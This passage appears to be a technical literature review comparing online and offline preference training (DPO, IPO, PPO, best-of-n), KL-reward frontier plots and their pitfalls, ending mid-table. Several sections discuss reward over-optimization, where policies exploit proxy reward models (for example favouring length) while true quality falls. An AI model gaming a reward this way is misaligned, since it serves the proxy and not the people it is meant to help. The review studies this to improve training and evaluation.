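The online policy trains on many responses that the fixed dataset doesn't contain, and this wider coverage is the simplest explanation for its advantage. To test it, Tang and colleagues saved all the training data from an online run, about 128,000 pairs over 4,000 steps in batches of 32. Offline training on this data in its original order has to reproduce the online run, since it starts from the same weights and makes the same updates. It did, with losses that matched to about 0.1% for most of the run, though even one or two missing batches made the learning curves diverge drastically.

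They then shuffled the responses and labels from the online run and trained on them again offline, with several learning rates and values of β. Performance was little better than with the original dataset, except on Chat Arena, where training on the shuffled data came close to the online result.

Order matters because, in the original sequence, each batch holds responses that the current policy is likely to write, so the loss corrects mistakes it is making now. After shuffling, the SFT model may train on responses from a much later policy that it would almost never produce, and the policy may spend its last steps on text it stopped writing long ago. The match doesn't have to be exact, since slight shuffling left the trade-off between reward and KL about the same and only substantial shuffling made it worse.

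### Better pairs did not help, but closer pairs did

Because a fixed dataset may also hold poor responses, Tang and colleagues tested whether better ones would produce a better policy. They had the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, write both responses in each pair, and the gold model labeled the pairs. Over 20,000 steps of offline training on these pairs, the policy's win rate rose slightly above the SFT model's and stayed there.

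The form of the loss probably explains much of this. IPO and DPO depend only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so raising the probability of both responses by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged. Training on two excellent responses therefore teaches the model which is better, but doesn't directly train it to write either. The theory behind offline methods predicts that the trained policy will improve on the policy that wrote the data, but here it was far worse. Tang and colleagues conjecture that the prediction fails because it assumes that the data could contain any response.

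They built two more datasets to separate quality, contrast and closeness to the SFT model. In the table, "step 800" and "step 4,000" refer to the online policy after that many training steps.

| The two responses in a pair | Contrast | Close to the SFT model | Result of offline training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset, both like SFT samples | Small | Both | Hard to beat |
| SFT model and step 800 | Larger | One | About as good, with the order depending on the dataset |
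| Step 800 and step 4,000 | Larger | Neither | Worse than pairs with an SFT response |
| Step 4,000 and step 4,000 | Small | Neither | Barely above the SFT model |

Offline training did better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model. These data are roughly on-policy at the start of training, so offline training can at least reproduce the first stage of online training. Widening the contrast between the two responses did not help on its own. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) reports a related result for DPO, using a dataset whose responses were replaced with six per prompt, sampled from the model before training and scored by a reward model. In several cases, DPO did better when trained on two random responses from the six than on the best and worst.

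### Policies that rank well and write badly

The online policies wrote better responses than the offline policies, even though they were worse at telling preferred responses from rejected ones, which is what IPO trains a policy to do. When each policy's implicit reward was used to classify pairs from the preference dataset, the offline policies reached 60–70% accuracy against the gold labels. The online policies stayed at about 50% or just below it, which is no better than chance, since each figure is based on only 256 pairs. Among the offline runs alone, accuracy and win rate had little correlation.

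The online policy does not train on a fixed set of pairs. As it improves, the distribution of its responses shifts and the next batch is different, so it never becomes good at classifying an old dataset. Instead, it learns to put more probability on promising responses. The offline loss shapes what the policy writes much less directly. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the dataset's preferred responses fell during training in every arm, most sharply in the offline one. The offline policies had mostly learned to rank pairs by lowering the probability of both responses, and lowering the rejected one more. The lost probability had to go to responses outside the dataset, which no label had covered.

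This makes accuracy on held-out pairs a poor guide for choosing an offline checkpoint, since it can keep rising after the writing stops improving. Both arms were also far from the optimum. If the gold preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the optimal policy ranks every pair correctly, but none of the trained policies, online or offline, ranked its own samples better than chance by a statistically significant margin.

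### A different loss and larger models

The gap between online and offline training may come from using losses that compare two responses. To test this, the team switched to best-of-2, a loss that only raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair, as supervised fine-tuning does. Online training still did better on two of the three datasets. On Chat Arena the two were about level, with offline training slightly better at high KL. With this loss, training on the shuffled data from an online run did about as well as the online run itself. Coverage therefore seems to explain much of the best-of-2 gap, while the IPO gap also depends on the order of the data. This is reasonable because a loss that only raises probabilities can't directly push the model toward unlabeled responses.

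The gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly as policies grew. The team repeated the comparison with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, still using the 770-million-parameter proxy, and took the 90th percentile of each method's results as its best performance. Offline training on the shuffled online data caught up considerably on two of three tasks. Offline training on the ordinary dataset gained on online training much more slowly, and the team could not tell whether the gap would level off. To stay within its computing budget, the team also used smaller batches and shorter runs for the larger models, which adds to the uncertainty. The results don't show what happens with models much bigger than 11 billion parameters.

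### What this implies for DPO and PPO

Tang and colleagues compared two sources of responses, and their result applies to PPO only if PPO uses fresh samples as well as IPO does. PPO's value function can cancel the gain from those samples. PPO-GT did worse than offline DPO in the 2023 sentiment test, so if fresh samples help, something else in those PPO runs must have hurt more than the samples helped.

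The task may also have mattered. Tang and colleagues mention concurrent work by Tajwar and others on cases where online training has no clear advantage, such as when the offline data already covers the highest rewards. Positive movie reviews come close to that case, since the reference policy writes many of them without tuning.

The comparison is fair because both arms learn from the same preferences, but it doesn't cover developers who can collect new human labels on the model's latest responses. Online training might have a larger advantage for them. However, the proxy is a smaller relative of the gold model, so it probably imitates the gold model more easily than it would imitate real people, which would favor the online arm.

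The KL axis has some noise. If the KL of individual responses varies by about as much as its average, 256 samples give an error of around 6%. For the 3-billion-parameter policies the team used only 32 prompts, which would make it about 18%. Errors of that size don't threaten a wide gap, but they make a narrow one, as on harmlessness, harder to read. (The KL formula in the paper has its ratio upside down. The estimation procedure in the appendix is the correct one for KL(π‖π_sft), the realized KL.)

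Tang and colleagues do not conclude that offline methods must perform worse than online ones. An offline method gradually becomes an online method if developers keep refreshing its dataset with samples from the newer model.

### Song and colleagues on coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, offer a theoretical reason for the gap. In Tang's experiment, "coverage" meant the responses that an online run had seen, but Song and colleagues say a dataset covers a policy if it has a reasonable chance of containing anything the policy might write. For data drawn from the reference policy, they define global coverage as a limit C on the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) that holds for every response and every possible policy π. They prove that DPO comes close to the best penalized objective under global coverage, with a shortfall that grows in proportion to C, and that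 no guarantee is possible without global coverage.

Their counterexample has no prompt and three responses, of which the reference generates y₁ and y₂ but never y₃. In the simplest case, y₁ and y₂ are equally likely under the reference and have equal true rewards. Suppose DPO has learned an implicit reward that is 0.1 too low for both. With β = 1, each then has a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.50, and the remaining 0.10 goes to y₃. Since the reference gives y₃ a probability of zero, KL(π‖π_ref) is infinite and the penalized objective is minus infinity. With β = 0.1, the same error sends about 63% of the probability to y₃. The error doesn't affect the DPO loss, because it is equal for both responses and cancels out of every pair.

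Real language models give every string a nonzero probability, so the KL would be finite. If the reference gave y₃ a probability of e⁻⁵⁰, the KL in the first case would be about 4.4 nats, which is still a lot for a response whose quality nobody has checked. The constant C would then be about e⁵⁰, so the guarantee for DPO would hold but be too loose to be useful.

Online RLHF avoids the counterexample by measuring KL on the policy's own samples. Song and colleagues prove that if the learned reward always lies between −R and R, the ideal RLHF policy has a KL of at most 2R/β. The policy's shortfall then depends only on how well the reference covers policies within that distance. This is a weaker condition than global coverage, but the bound can be loose. With R = 1 and β = 0.05 it allows 40 nats, and they note that even a policy with a bounded KL may give some responses exponentially more probability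 than the reference does. Their theory gives online RLHF a guarantee that DPO lacks, but it does not predict the size of the gap between them at a KL of 5 nats, for example.

The result is also a worst case: it proves that some policy satisfies DPO's training criterion and performs terribly, but training may never find that policy. Song and colleagues examined what happens in practice with two small simulations. In the first, 100 responses shared 16 features, and DPO trained on pairs from only 50 of them. DPO correctly raised the probability of the best response, which was not among the 50, and lowered the probability of the preferred responses it had trained on. Online learning did the same. In the second, the responses had no features in common, so learning about one gave no information about the rest. DPO then moved probability onto responses it had not trained on, regardless of their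 quality. The fall in the probability of preferred responses, which Tang and colleagues also observed, can therefore be healthy or harmful, depending on whether the model generalizes well from its data.

### Adding an online KL penalty to DPO

The remedy is therefore to keep DPO's loss and measure how far the policy drifts from π_ref. Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) trains on the fixed pairs with DPO. At each step, it also samples some responses from the current policy, uses them to estimate KL(π‖π_ref), and adds that estimate to the loss as a penalty with weight λ. These samples need no labels, so HyPO requires no reward model or value function.

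Song and colleagues tested it on Reddit summaries with Pythia models. They used β = 0.05 for both methods, λ = 0.0001 for HyPO and three random seeds. GPT-4 judged the win rates on 600 prompts.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL(π‖π_ref), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% (± 2.5) | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% (± 2.4) | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% (± 0.4) | 69.0 |
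| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% (± 1.9) | 49.0 |

HyPO had a higher win rate and a lower KL than DPO at both model sizes, although for the smaller model the difference in win rate is less than twice the spread across seeds. The summaries have at most 53 tokens, so the larger DPO model had drifted by at least 1.3 nats per token, which is a lot. HyPO also kept the KL down better than DPO when training ran for five epochs instead of one.

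The table has only one point per method for each model. A larger β would also have reduced DPO's KL, but Song and colleagues did not sweep it, so the table shows that HyPO improves on DPO at one setting but doesn't show how their frontiers compare. Generating fresh samples also makes training slower. On the same four GPUs, a summarization run took one to two hours with DPO and four to five with HyPO. A larger chat experiment took 3 hours with DPO and 18 with HyPO.

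HyPO's win rate was still lower than published results for PPO on the same task. HyPO also measures KL on fresh samples, so online training probably has some other benefit. Song and colleagues suggest that a separately learned reward function may generalize better than DPO's implicit one. This fits Tang's experiments, where the proxy preference model classified pairs more accurately than policies of the same size.

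### Why the penalty weakens offline

The DPO and IPO losses contain a kind of KL penalty even though nobody computes the KL. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, show where it is and why it fails offline. Call the gap between the two log-ratios ρ. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so ρ is zero, and near that point the loss is approximately

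constant − a·ρ + b·ρ²

with a and b positive. The linear term rewards the policy for preferring the better response. The squared term pulls ρ back to zero and works as a brake. Earlier work had shown that if the current policy writes both responses, the average gradient of the squared term is proportional to the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref). Online training with these losses thus gets a genuine KL penalty without asking for one.

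In offline training, the responses come from the reference, and the equivalence holds only while the policy stays close to it. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with a choice among four actions. When β was large, the gradient of the squared term pointed almost the same way as the KL gradient. When β was small and the policy had moved far from the reference, the two gradients quickly diverged and could even point in opposite directions. The squared term therefore limits KL least when the policy has drifted far, which is when a limit is most needed. This would also account for Tang's shuffling result, since shuffling separates the data from the policy that generated them and so undermines the limit on KL.

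Nguyen and colleagues then tried to restore the KL regularization without new samples. They used importance sampling, multiplying each pair's loss by the product of the π/π_ref ratios for the preferred and rejected responses, so that the reference policy's data count as if the current policy had written them. They capped the weights to keep a few huge ones from dominating. They tested the method on Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using a gold reward model to label the pairs and judge the outputs, and plotted win rate against the square root of KL.

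At β = 0.01, DPO and most of the published fixes for it drifted far from the reference model and lost win rate. The weighted version avoided the decline, stopping at a KL of about 30 nats (a square root of about 5.5). At β = 0.1 it moved further from the reference than the other methods and had a higher win rate, so the weighting does not simply keep the model close to the reference. The unweighted methods' win rates peaked after 30–40% of the data.

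This supports the explanation of the gap, with two reservations. The experiment had no online arm, so we cannot tell how much of the online advantage the weighting recovers. The weights also shrank during training as the policy moved away from the dataset's responses, until there was little left to learn from. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a form of early stopping, so some of the benefit may come from stopping at a good moment rather than from a better KL penalty.

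### How fresh the samples have to be

Other studies from 2025 also bear on the advantage of online training, though they don't compare two arms at matched KL as Tang did. The closest is *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025), which plots a frontier for online DPO on Reddit summaries, using runs that range from fully fresh samples to increasingly outdated ones. With fresh samples, online DPO won 85% of comparisons. The paper also discusses other work from that year, which found that staler samples could lower the win rate or increase the drift from the reference, in agreement with Tang's partial shuffling. But the paper's own method, which trains faster by learning from slightly outdated samples, had results on or beyond this frontier, so how much staleness hurts evidently depends on the algorithm. All these samples still came from recent versions of the policy, so the comparison doesn't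 apply to a fixed dataset.

Sampling at every step may not be the best choice. *Humanline* (2025) runs online DPO in rounds, with one batch of new responses per round, because sampling at every step was slower and more expensive and gave worse results. It also resets the reference model to the latest checkpoint at the start of each round. The loss then limits how far the model moves within a round but doesn't directly limit its total drift from the original SFT model, so a frontier plot for such a method should measure KL from the original.

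### When a model's own samples are the worse choice

The clearest evidence that online training is not better in general comes from *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* by Sun, Li and colleagues (2025). They ran DPO for two rounds on three models. In each round, the preference pairs came either from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, or from the model itself. The same preference model labeled all the pairs. The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of instructions, corrected for answer length.

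| Pairs used | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B (SFT only) | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Dataset | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own samples | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Dataset, then dataset | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Dataset, then own samples | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

Llama, which had already been through its developer's preference training, always gained more from its own samples than from the dataset, and two rounds of training on them took it to 44.5. Zephyr, which started from supervised fine-tuning alone, gained more than twice as much from the dataset as from its own samples in the first round, but its own samples worked better after that. Phi-2 did best on the dataset throughout, although its changes are so small that they may be noise.

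Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. Early on, a model needs varied pairs to learn what people prefer, and its own samples are too similar to provide them. Later it needs high-quality pairs, and its own samples are better. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) similarly cautions that relying too heavily on a model's own samples can make training unstable and sharply lower performance. It leaves open when such samples help.

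The conflict with Tang's results may be smaller than it looks. Tang's SFT model had trained on responses from the same datasets that supplied the offline pairs, and it may have been past the stage where Zephyr began. Sun and colleagues also did not match the models on KL. Zephyr's 12.7-point gain from the dataset may have come with far more divergence than its 5.6-point gain from its own samples, and win rates alone don't show whether a model gained more per unit of KL or just diverged further.

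## The case that a frontier plot cannot rank the methods alone

Sun and colleagues did not match their models on KL, but matching would not have settled which kind of training is better, because neither axis of a frontier plot can be assumed to mean the same thing for two different methods. This problem affects both the 2023 result favoring DPO and Tang's result favoring online training.

These doubts matter because researchers still use frontier plots to rank methods. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write that it is customary to compare methods by plotting expected reward or win rate against KL(π‖π_ref). *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), for example, sweeps β for each method on three datasets and ranks its own method first because that method's curve is highest.

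### Gold reward and proxy reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how misleading a learned reward can be. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. With it they labeled 100,000 pairs of responses to instruction prompts, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They held out a tenth of these comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a GPT-3 policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score.

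One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, its top response described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results on a single prompt are erratic, and the top response out of 30,000, a pothole, had a higher gold score than the sponge. Averaged over many prompts, however, gold reward follows a smooth curve that first rises with KL and later falls.

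Gao and colleagues fitted these curves using d, the square root of KL(π‖π_ref), and two constants a and b for each method:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

R is the average gold score relative to the starting policy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement-learning curve at d = e^(a/b − 1). The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails close to the starting policy. The team kept it because the alternatives extrapolated worse or needed another constant.

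The square root follows from the effect of small changes to the policy. A slight tilt towards high reward raises the mean reward by about Var/β and the KL by about Var/(2β²) nats, where Var is the variance of the reward under the reference, so the gain is about √(2·Var·KL). Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that this is only an approximation, and that the exact gain of the optimal policy is β times the sum of KL(π*‖π_ref) and KL(π_ref‖π*). In the toy case of a 0-or-1 reward, the square-root rule gives a mean reward of about 0.76 at 0.13 nats, close to the true 0.75. At 0.69 nats it gives 1.09, although the reward cannot exceed 1.

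These laws describe two separate problems with a proxy. If the proxy equaled the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward would come with about half a point of gold reward. Gold reward would rise more slowly than proxy reward but never fall, and the proxy would still put policies in roughly the right order. Gold reward does fall, so noise can't be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to proxies scoring text unlike their training data. A proxy that learned to reward longer answers, for example, may keep doing so after extra length stops helping.

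### Why a KL penalty helped on one reward and not the other

Most of Gao's PPO runs had no KL penalty. When the team added one, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL, but its gold reward at that KL did not measurably improve. PPO with the penalty would therefore beat PPO without it on a plot of proxy reward against KL, even though the two would tie on gold reward.

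Gao and colleagues compare the KL penalty to early stopping, because the penalty made the run settle at some KL instead of continuing. One of them later told a reader that the gold-reward curves overlapped, so early stopping alone could reach any point on the gold frontier. He cautioned that the result was sensitive to hyperparameters and that the team was less confident in it than in the paper's other findings. The team judged the overlap from the plotted curves and had no data on whether an early-stopped model and a penalized model at the same KL resemble each other.

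The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says instead that a higher penalty does reduce over-optimization at a given KL but may take more training steps to reach that KL. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated Gao's experiment with open models and deliberately mislabeled 25% of the pairs to imitate disagreement among human raters. With a single reward model, only a penalty coefficient of 0.2 eliminated over-optimization, and it substantially reduced gold reward. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss of gold reward, when the policy trained against a conservative combination of five reward models, such as the lowest of their scores or their average minus a term for how much they disagree.

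A PPO curve therefore depends on the reward model as well as on PPO. Gao and colleagues use their law to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh labels during the run. With k rounds that each cover an equal share of the distance d, the predicted gold reward rises by b·d·ln k. They had not tested this estimate, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every round. If it holds, two developers running identical PPO code could report quite different frontiers because one of them collected labels more often.

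Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the strength of the KL penalty, β, also changes how much reward errors matter. If the proxy overrates a response by N, the response's weight under the proxy's optimal policy is e^(N/β) times its weight under the gold reward's optimal policy, before normalization. An error of 0.5 multiplies the weight by about 1.6 at β = 1 and by about 150 at β = 0.1, so errors that hardly matter near the reference can dominate at the high-KL end of a plot.

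The 2023 sentiment plot has a stronger vertical axis because the classifier that produced the labels also scored the outputs. The vertical axis in Monteiro Paes and colleagues' plot is weaker because it shows the learned reward that PPO and GRPO were trained to maximize. Their finding that both methods fall short of the ceiling holds for that reward, but a method closer to the ceiling might write better summaries or be better at finding the reward model's mistakes.

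### Whether a nat means the same for every method

Gao and colleagues also question the use of KL as the horizontal axis. They found that KL gives clean trends within one method but write that it "should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between different optimization algorithms". They argue that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises the KL without raising either the gold or the proxy reward. Conversely, a very small, well-targeted change can substantially alter a policy's behavior while adding little KL.

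Suppose the reference model opens one answer in twenty with "Certainly", the tuned model opens every answer that way, and the word has no effect on the reward. The change adds ln 20, or about 3 nats, to the KL divergence. Now suppose the reference model insults the user in one answer out of a thousand, and the tuned model does so in one out of ten. That adds about 0.37 nats, the same KL divergence that raised the mean reward from 0.50 to 0.90 in the earlier toy case.

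The quoted warning is about using KL to measure how much optimization a method has applied, so it doesn't rule out every use of KL to compare methods. A frontier plot uses KL as a quantity to keep low. If drifting from the reference is bad in itself, the 3 nats from "Certainly" belong on the axis, and a method that adds KL this way without gaining reward should plot lower. But developers mostly care about KL because they want to keep the model's other abilities. An opening word does little damage to those, so counting its 3 nats makes the method look worse than it is. How much a frontier plot can show about DPO and PPO therefore depends largely on whether KL is meant to measure drift itself or damage to the model's other abilities.

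*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) also argues against relying on KL, because policies with the same KL can behave in radically different ways. It reports large differences in response length that did not appear in the estimated KL. It warns that a method trained against an estimate of KL may learn to exploit errors in that estimate. Best-of-n avoids this because it never estimates the KL.

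### How much KL best-of-n uses

The KL of best-of-n has a simple formula. Rank all possible responses to a prompt by reward, and let u be the share that score below a given response. Under the reference model, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, the density at u is n·u^(n−1), which is also the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio gives

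KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

That is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 3.86 nats for n = 128. For n = 12,500, the largest n that Coste and colleagues had the compute to run, it is 8.4 nats. Doubling n doubles the compute needed for sampling but adds at most 0.69 nats, so reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion samples per prompt.

PPO easily reaches much larger KL values. Most of Coste's PPO runs stayed below 150 nats, and the plots cut off the runs that went higher. Coste et al. attribute the difference in scale to both the algorithms and the way the KL is calculated. In Gao's experiments, PPO used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve gold reward and to over-optimize. Without a penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each step changes a policy that earlier steps have changed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the same comparison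 and adds that researchers watch the KL during training because a very large value can indicate a bug.

Gao and colleagues also plotted gold reward against proxy reward, and there PPO and best-of-n looked much more similar than they did against KL. PPO at first needed more proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but it reached a higher peak. Since best-of-n did better per nat of KL and PPO had the higher peak, which method is better depends on which of these the reader cares about.

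The formula for best-of-n's KL assumes that the n draws are all different, and Beirami and colleagues prove that in general it is only an upper bound on the true KL. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one with a higher reward. The true KL can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n, but the formula gives 3.86 nats for n = 128. The formula is usually accurate for long responses. If no single response has a probability above one in a million, their bound limits the error at n = 128 to about 0.03 nats. The error can be larger for short or highly predictable answers. Because the formula never understates the KL, best-of-n's true frontier is at least as good as the one the formula gives.

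In their 2023 dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO. By the same formula, its KL from the reference was at most 3.86 nats, near the bottom of the range of KL targets for PPO in their sentiment test. DPO matched or beat best-of-128 on win rate, but this doesn't show how DPO would do against a PPO model that had moved much further from the reference.

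### Over-optimization without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO suffers from over-optimization even though it has no separate reward model.

They fine-tuned Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summarization, then trained them on about 92,000 pairs of summaries with one of three losses: DPO, IPO or Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC). SLiC's loss depends on the same gap between log-ratios as the other two, but it stops falling once β times the gap reaches 1. They tested seven values of β for each loss and model size. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and they used the models' win rates in place of gold reward.

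With all three losses, the win rate rose with KL and then fell, as Tang and colleagues found for IPO. One full pass through the data was often too much training. The runs with the weakest KL constraint usually performed best after a quarter of the data, then got worse as KL kept rising. At a batch size of 128, a quarter of the data is only about 180 training steps, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150.

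IPO over-optimized less than DPO and SLiC, which behaved similarly to each other, and it generally ended at a lower KL for the same β. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL at the same settings and began to over-optimize almost at once. The largest model's KL was better controlled, and with IPO it showed little or no over-optimization. A smaller test with DPO and SLiC on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and Anthropic's dialogue data showed similar trends, so the hump isn't peculiar to Pythia or to summarization.

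The team then fitted Gao's reinforcement-learning law to the win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the square root of KL, fitted about as well, and Gao found that shape for best-of-n. Gao's two laws differ in how quickly the gold reward falls at high KL, and these data can't distinguish them. The fit therefore confirms that win rates rise and then fall as KL grows, but it does not show that DPO over-optimizes in the way PPO does.

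Length explains part of the over-optimization. DPO tends to produce longer answers than the data warrant, and an earlier remedy adds a correction term to the loss. When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tried it on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the corrected version won more often after they adjusted win rates for length. But it did worse than ordinary DPO at low KL, and it still over-optimized, perhaps more severely. Because the curves cross, neither version has the better frontier overall, and the choice between them depends on how much KL a developer will accept.

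They also measured how well response length alone predicted the log-ratio, log(π/π_ref). Length predicted it best for the smallest model and for models with small KL budgets. They hypothesize that a model with limited capacity or a tight KL budget relies more on simple features. If so, a model's gains may depend most on superficial features at the low-KL end of a frontier, which is often regarded as the safe end.

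The underlying cause is probably that the loss constrains only the responses in the dataset, as Song and colleagues identified. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested this by training a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree, using three demonstrations and a single preference. All three losses moved substantial probability onto paths outside the preference data, and repeated DPO runs gave noticeably different results.

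This study had no PPO arm, so it can't show which method over-optimizes less. It does show that the vertical axis needs the same treatment for DPO as for PPO. As in Tang's experiments, accuracy at ranking pairs had little or no value for predicting how well a model wrote, and the training loss was no better. To find where quality peaks, a developer has to evaluate the model's outputs directly.

### What a fair plot has to state

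The reward is the first thing to report, and the choice of checkpoints comes close behind. Had the 2024 team plotted only the end of each run, many of their models would have appeared past their peak. Studies differ considerably on these points:

| | Reward on the vertical axis | Checkpoints | Settings tried | KL measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 sentiment test | The classifier that produced the labels | Every 100 steps | Four each for DPO and PPO | Sum of per-token KLs on test prompts |
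| Gao's study of PPO and best-of-n | Gold model, with the proxy alongside | Throughout training | Mostly default PPO settings | Formula for best-of-n |
| Three direct losses on Reddit summaries, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo win rate | End of the epoch, plus four earlier ones | Seven β per loss and model size | 256 held-out prompts |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues' ceiling test | The learned reward used in training | Checkpoints of the best run | Extensive sweep for PPO and GRPO | Beirami's estimator for best-of-n |

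The width of the sweep matters partly because a frontier keeps only the best points, and the best of many noisy results looks better than the best of a few. With 256 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 3 percentage points. Suppose two methods are equally good, but one gets 4 runs at a given KL and the other gets 20. If the errors are independent, the best of the 4 will on average look about 3 points better than it is, and the best of the 20 nearly 6 points better, so the methods will appear 2 to 3 points apart. Evaluating the winning runs again on fresh prompts would remove this gap.

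Besides trying an equal number of settings, a fair sweep has to cover the same range of realized KL for both methods, with enough runs in each part of the range. It should also vary whatever else affects each method's results, such as the learning rate. Where one method has no runs, the plot provides no evidence about it, and a line drawn between distant points can hide this.

The KL estimate is also noisy. The usual method samples responses from the tuned model and averages log(π/π_ref) over them. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that this estimate is correct on average but varies a great deal, and can be negative even though KL divergence never is. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference gives each 0.5. The true KL is 0.37 nats, but a single sample gives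 0.59 nine times out of ten and −1.61 the rest of the time.

Many RLHF libraries add π_ref/π − 1 to each sample's log-ratio so that the estimate can't go below zero. This correction can make the estimate noisier. A response that is 100 times likelier under the reference than under the tuned model contributes −4.6 to the plain estimate and +94.4 to the corrected one. Amini and colleagues instead calculate the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position of a sampled response and add these up. In the two-token example this gives 0.37 every time. Their method is also right on average, and they prove that its variance is never higher than that of the plain estimate. Tang and colleagues calculated the KL this way in their evaluation.

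The KL estimator can affect training as well as measurement. Amini and colleagues applied the same idea to the gradient of the KL penalty when tuning GPT-2 models on the movie-review task. Compared with the plain estimate, this made training more stable, and the resulting models appeared on the reward–KL frontier significantly more often. Some of PPO's apparent disadvantage in a given plot could therefore come from the KL estimator in its training code.

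### What a good plot can still show

Frontier plots are still useful when two methods aim at the same gold reward and their sweeps cover the same range of KL, because the plot then compares them on the objective both were designed to pursue. The shortfall from the ceiling at a given KL is β·KL(π‖π*), however the policy was produced. This shortfall includes the orthogonal changes that worry Gao and colleagues. Anyone who thinks irrelevant drift should not be penalized is objecting to the KL penalty in the objective, and would need to put another measure of damage, such as scores on tests of general ability, on the horizontal axis.

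KL is also worth keeping. Beirami and colleagues note that a tuned model with a small KL from the reference largely preserves the reference's capabilities, whatever those are. A benchmark can check only the abilities its designers thought of. The KL guarantee means much less at 50 or 100 nats, where the reference would almost never produce the tuned model's typical responses.

Adding Monteiro Paes and colleagues' estimated ceiling to the plot helps show how much a gap between the curves matters. A gap of 0.05 in reward matters little if both curves are far below the ceiling, but a lot if one of them reaches it.

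A frontier plot is also better evidence of what a method can do than of what it can't. Each point on DPO's curve in the 2023 sentiment test is a model that DPO produced, with its reward measured by the true classifier, so DPO can reach that point, apart from measurement noise. PPO's lower curve shows only what those PPO runs reached.

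## Were the PPO baselines trained well enough?

PPO's curve in the sentiment test could be low because the method is weak or the runs were badly set up. The question still matters because papers such as *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) continue to cite the 2023 result as evidence against PPO. Two studies from 2024 tuned PPO more carefully and found that it beat DPO, by a wide margin on programming tasks and by about a point on general benchmarks. Neither study reports how far the trained models moved from the reference model.

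### Three changes to PPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) added three changes, one at a time, to a PPO implementation based on an open-source library.

The first was advantage normalization. The advantage is how much better a choice did than the value function expected, and normalizing rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. This removes any offset shared by the whole batch, and the size of an update no longer depends on the scale of the reward. The missing β log Z(x) term that Rafailov and colleagues blamed for PPO's noise is also an offset, but it varies between prompts, so normalization removes only its average.

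Next, Xu and colleagues raised the batch size from 64 responses to 512, which cuts the random error in a batch's average by a factor of nearly three. Finally, they updated the reference model as a slow moving average of the policy, so the KL penalty keeps the policy close to its own recent versions instead of to the SFT model. They reasoned that a fixed reference keeps the policy too close to the SFT model on hard tasks.

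They tested the changes on Anthropic's dialogue data with Llama 2 7B, and on two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContest, with Code Llama 34B. A separate reward model, which no method had trained against, scored the dialogue. The code columns show the share of problems solved by at least one of 5 programs per problem for APPS, or 1,000 for CodeContest.

| | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
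|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
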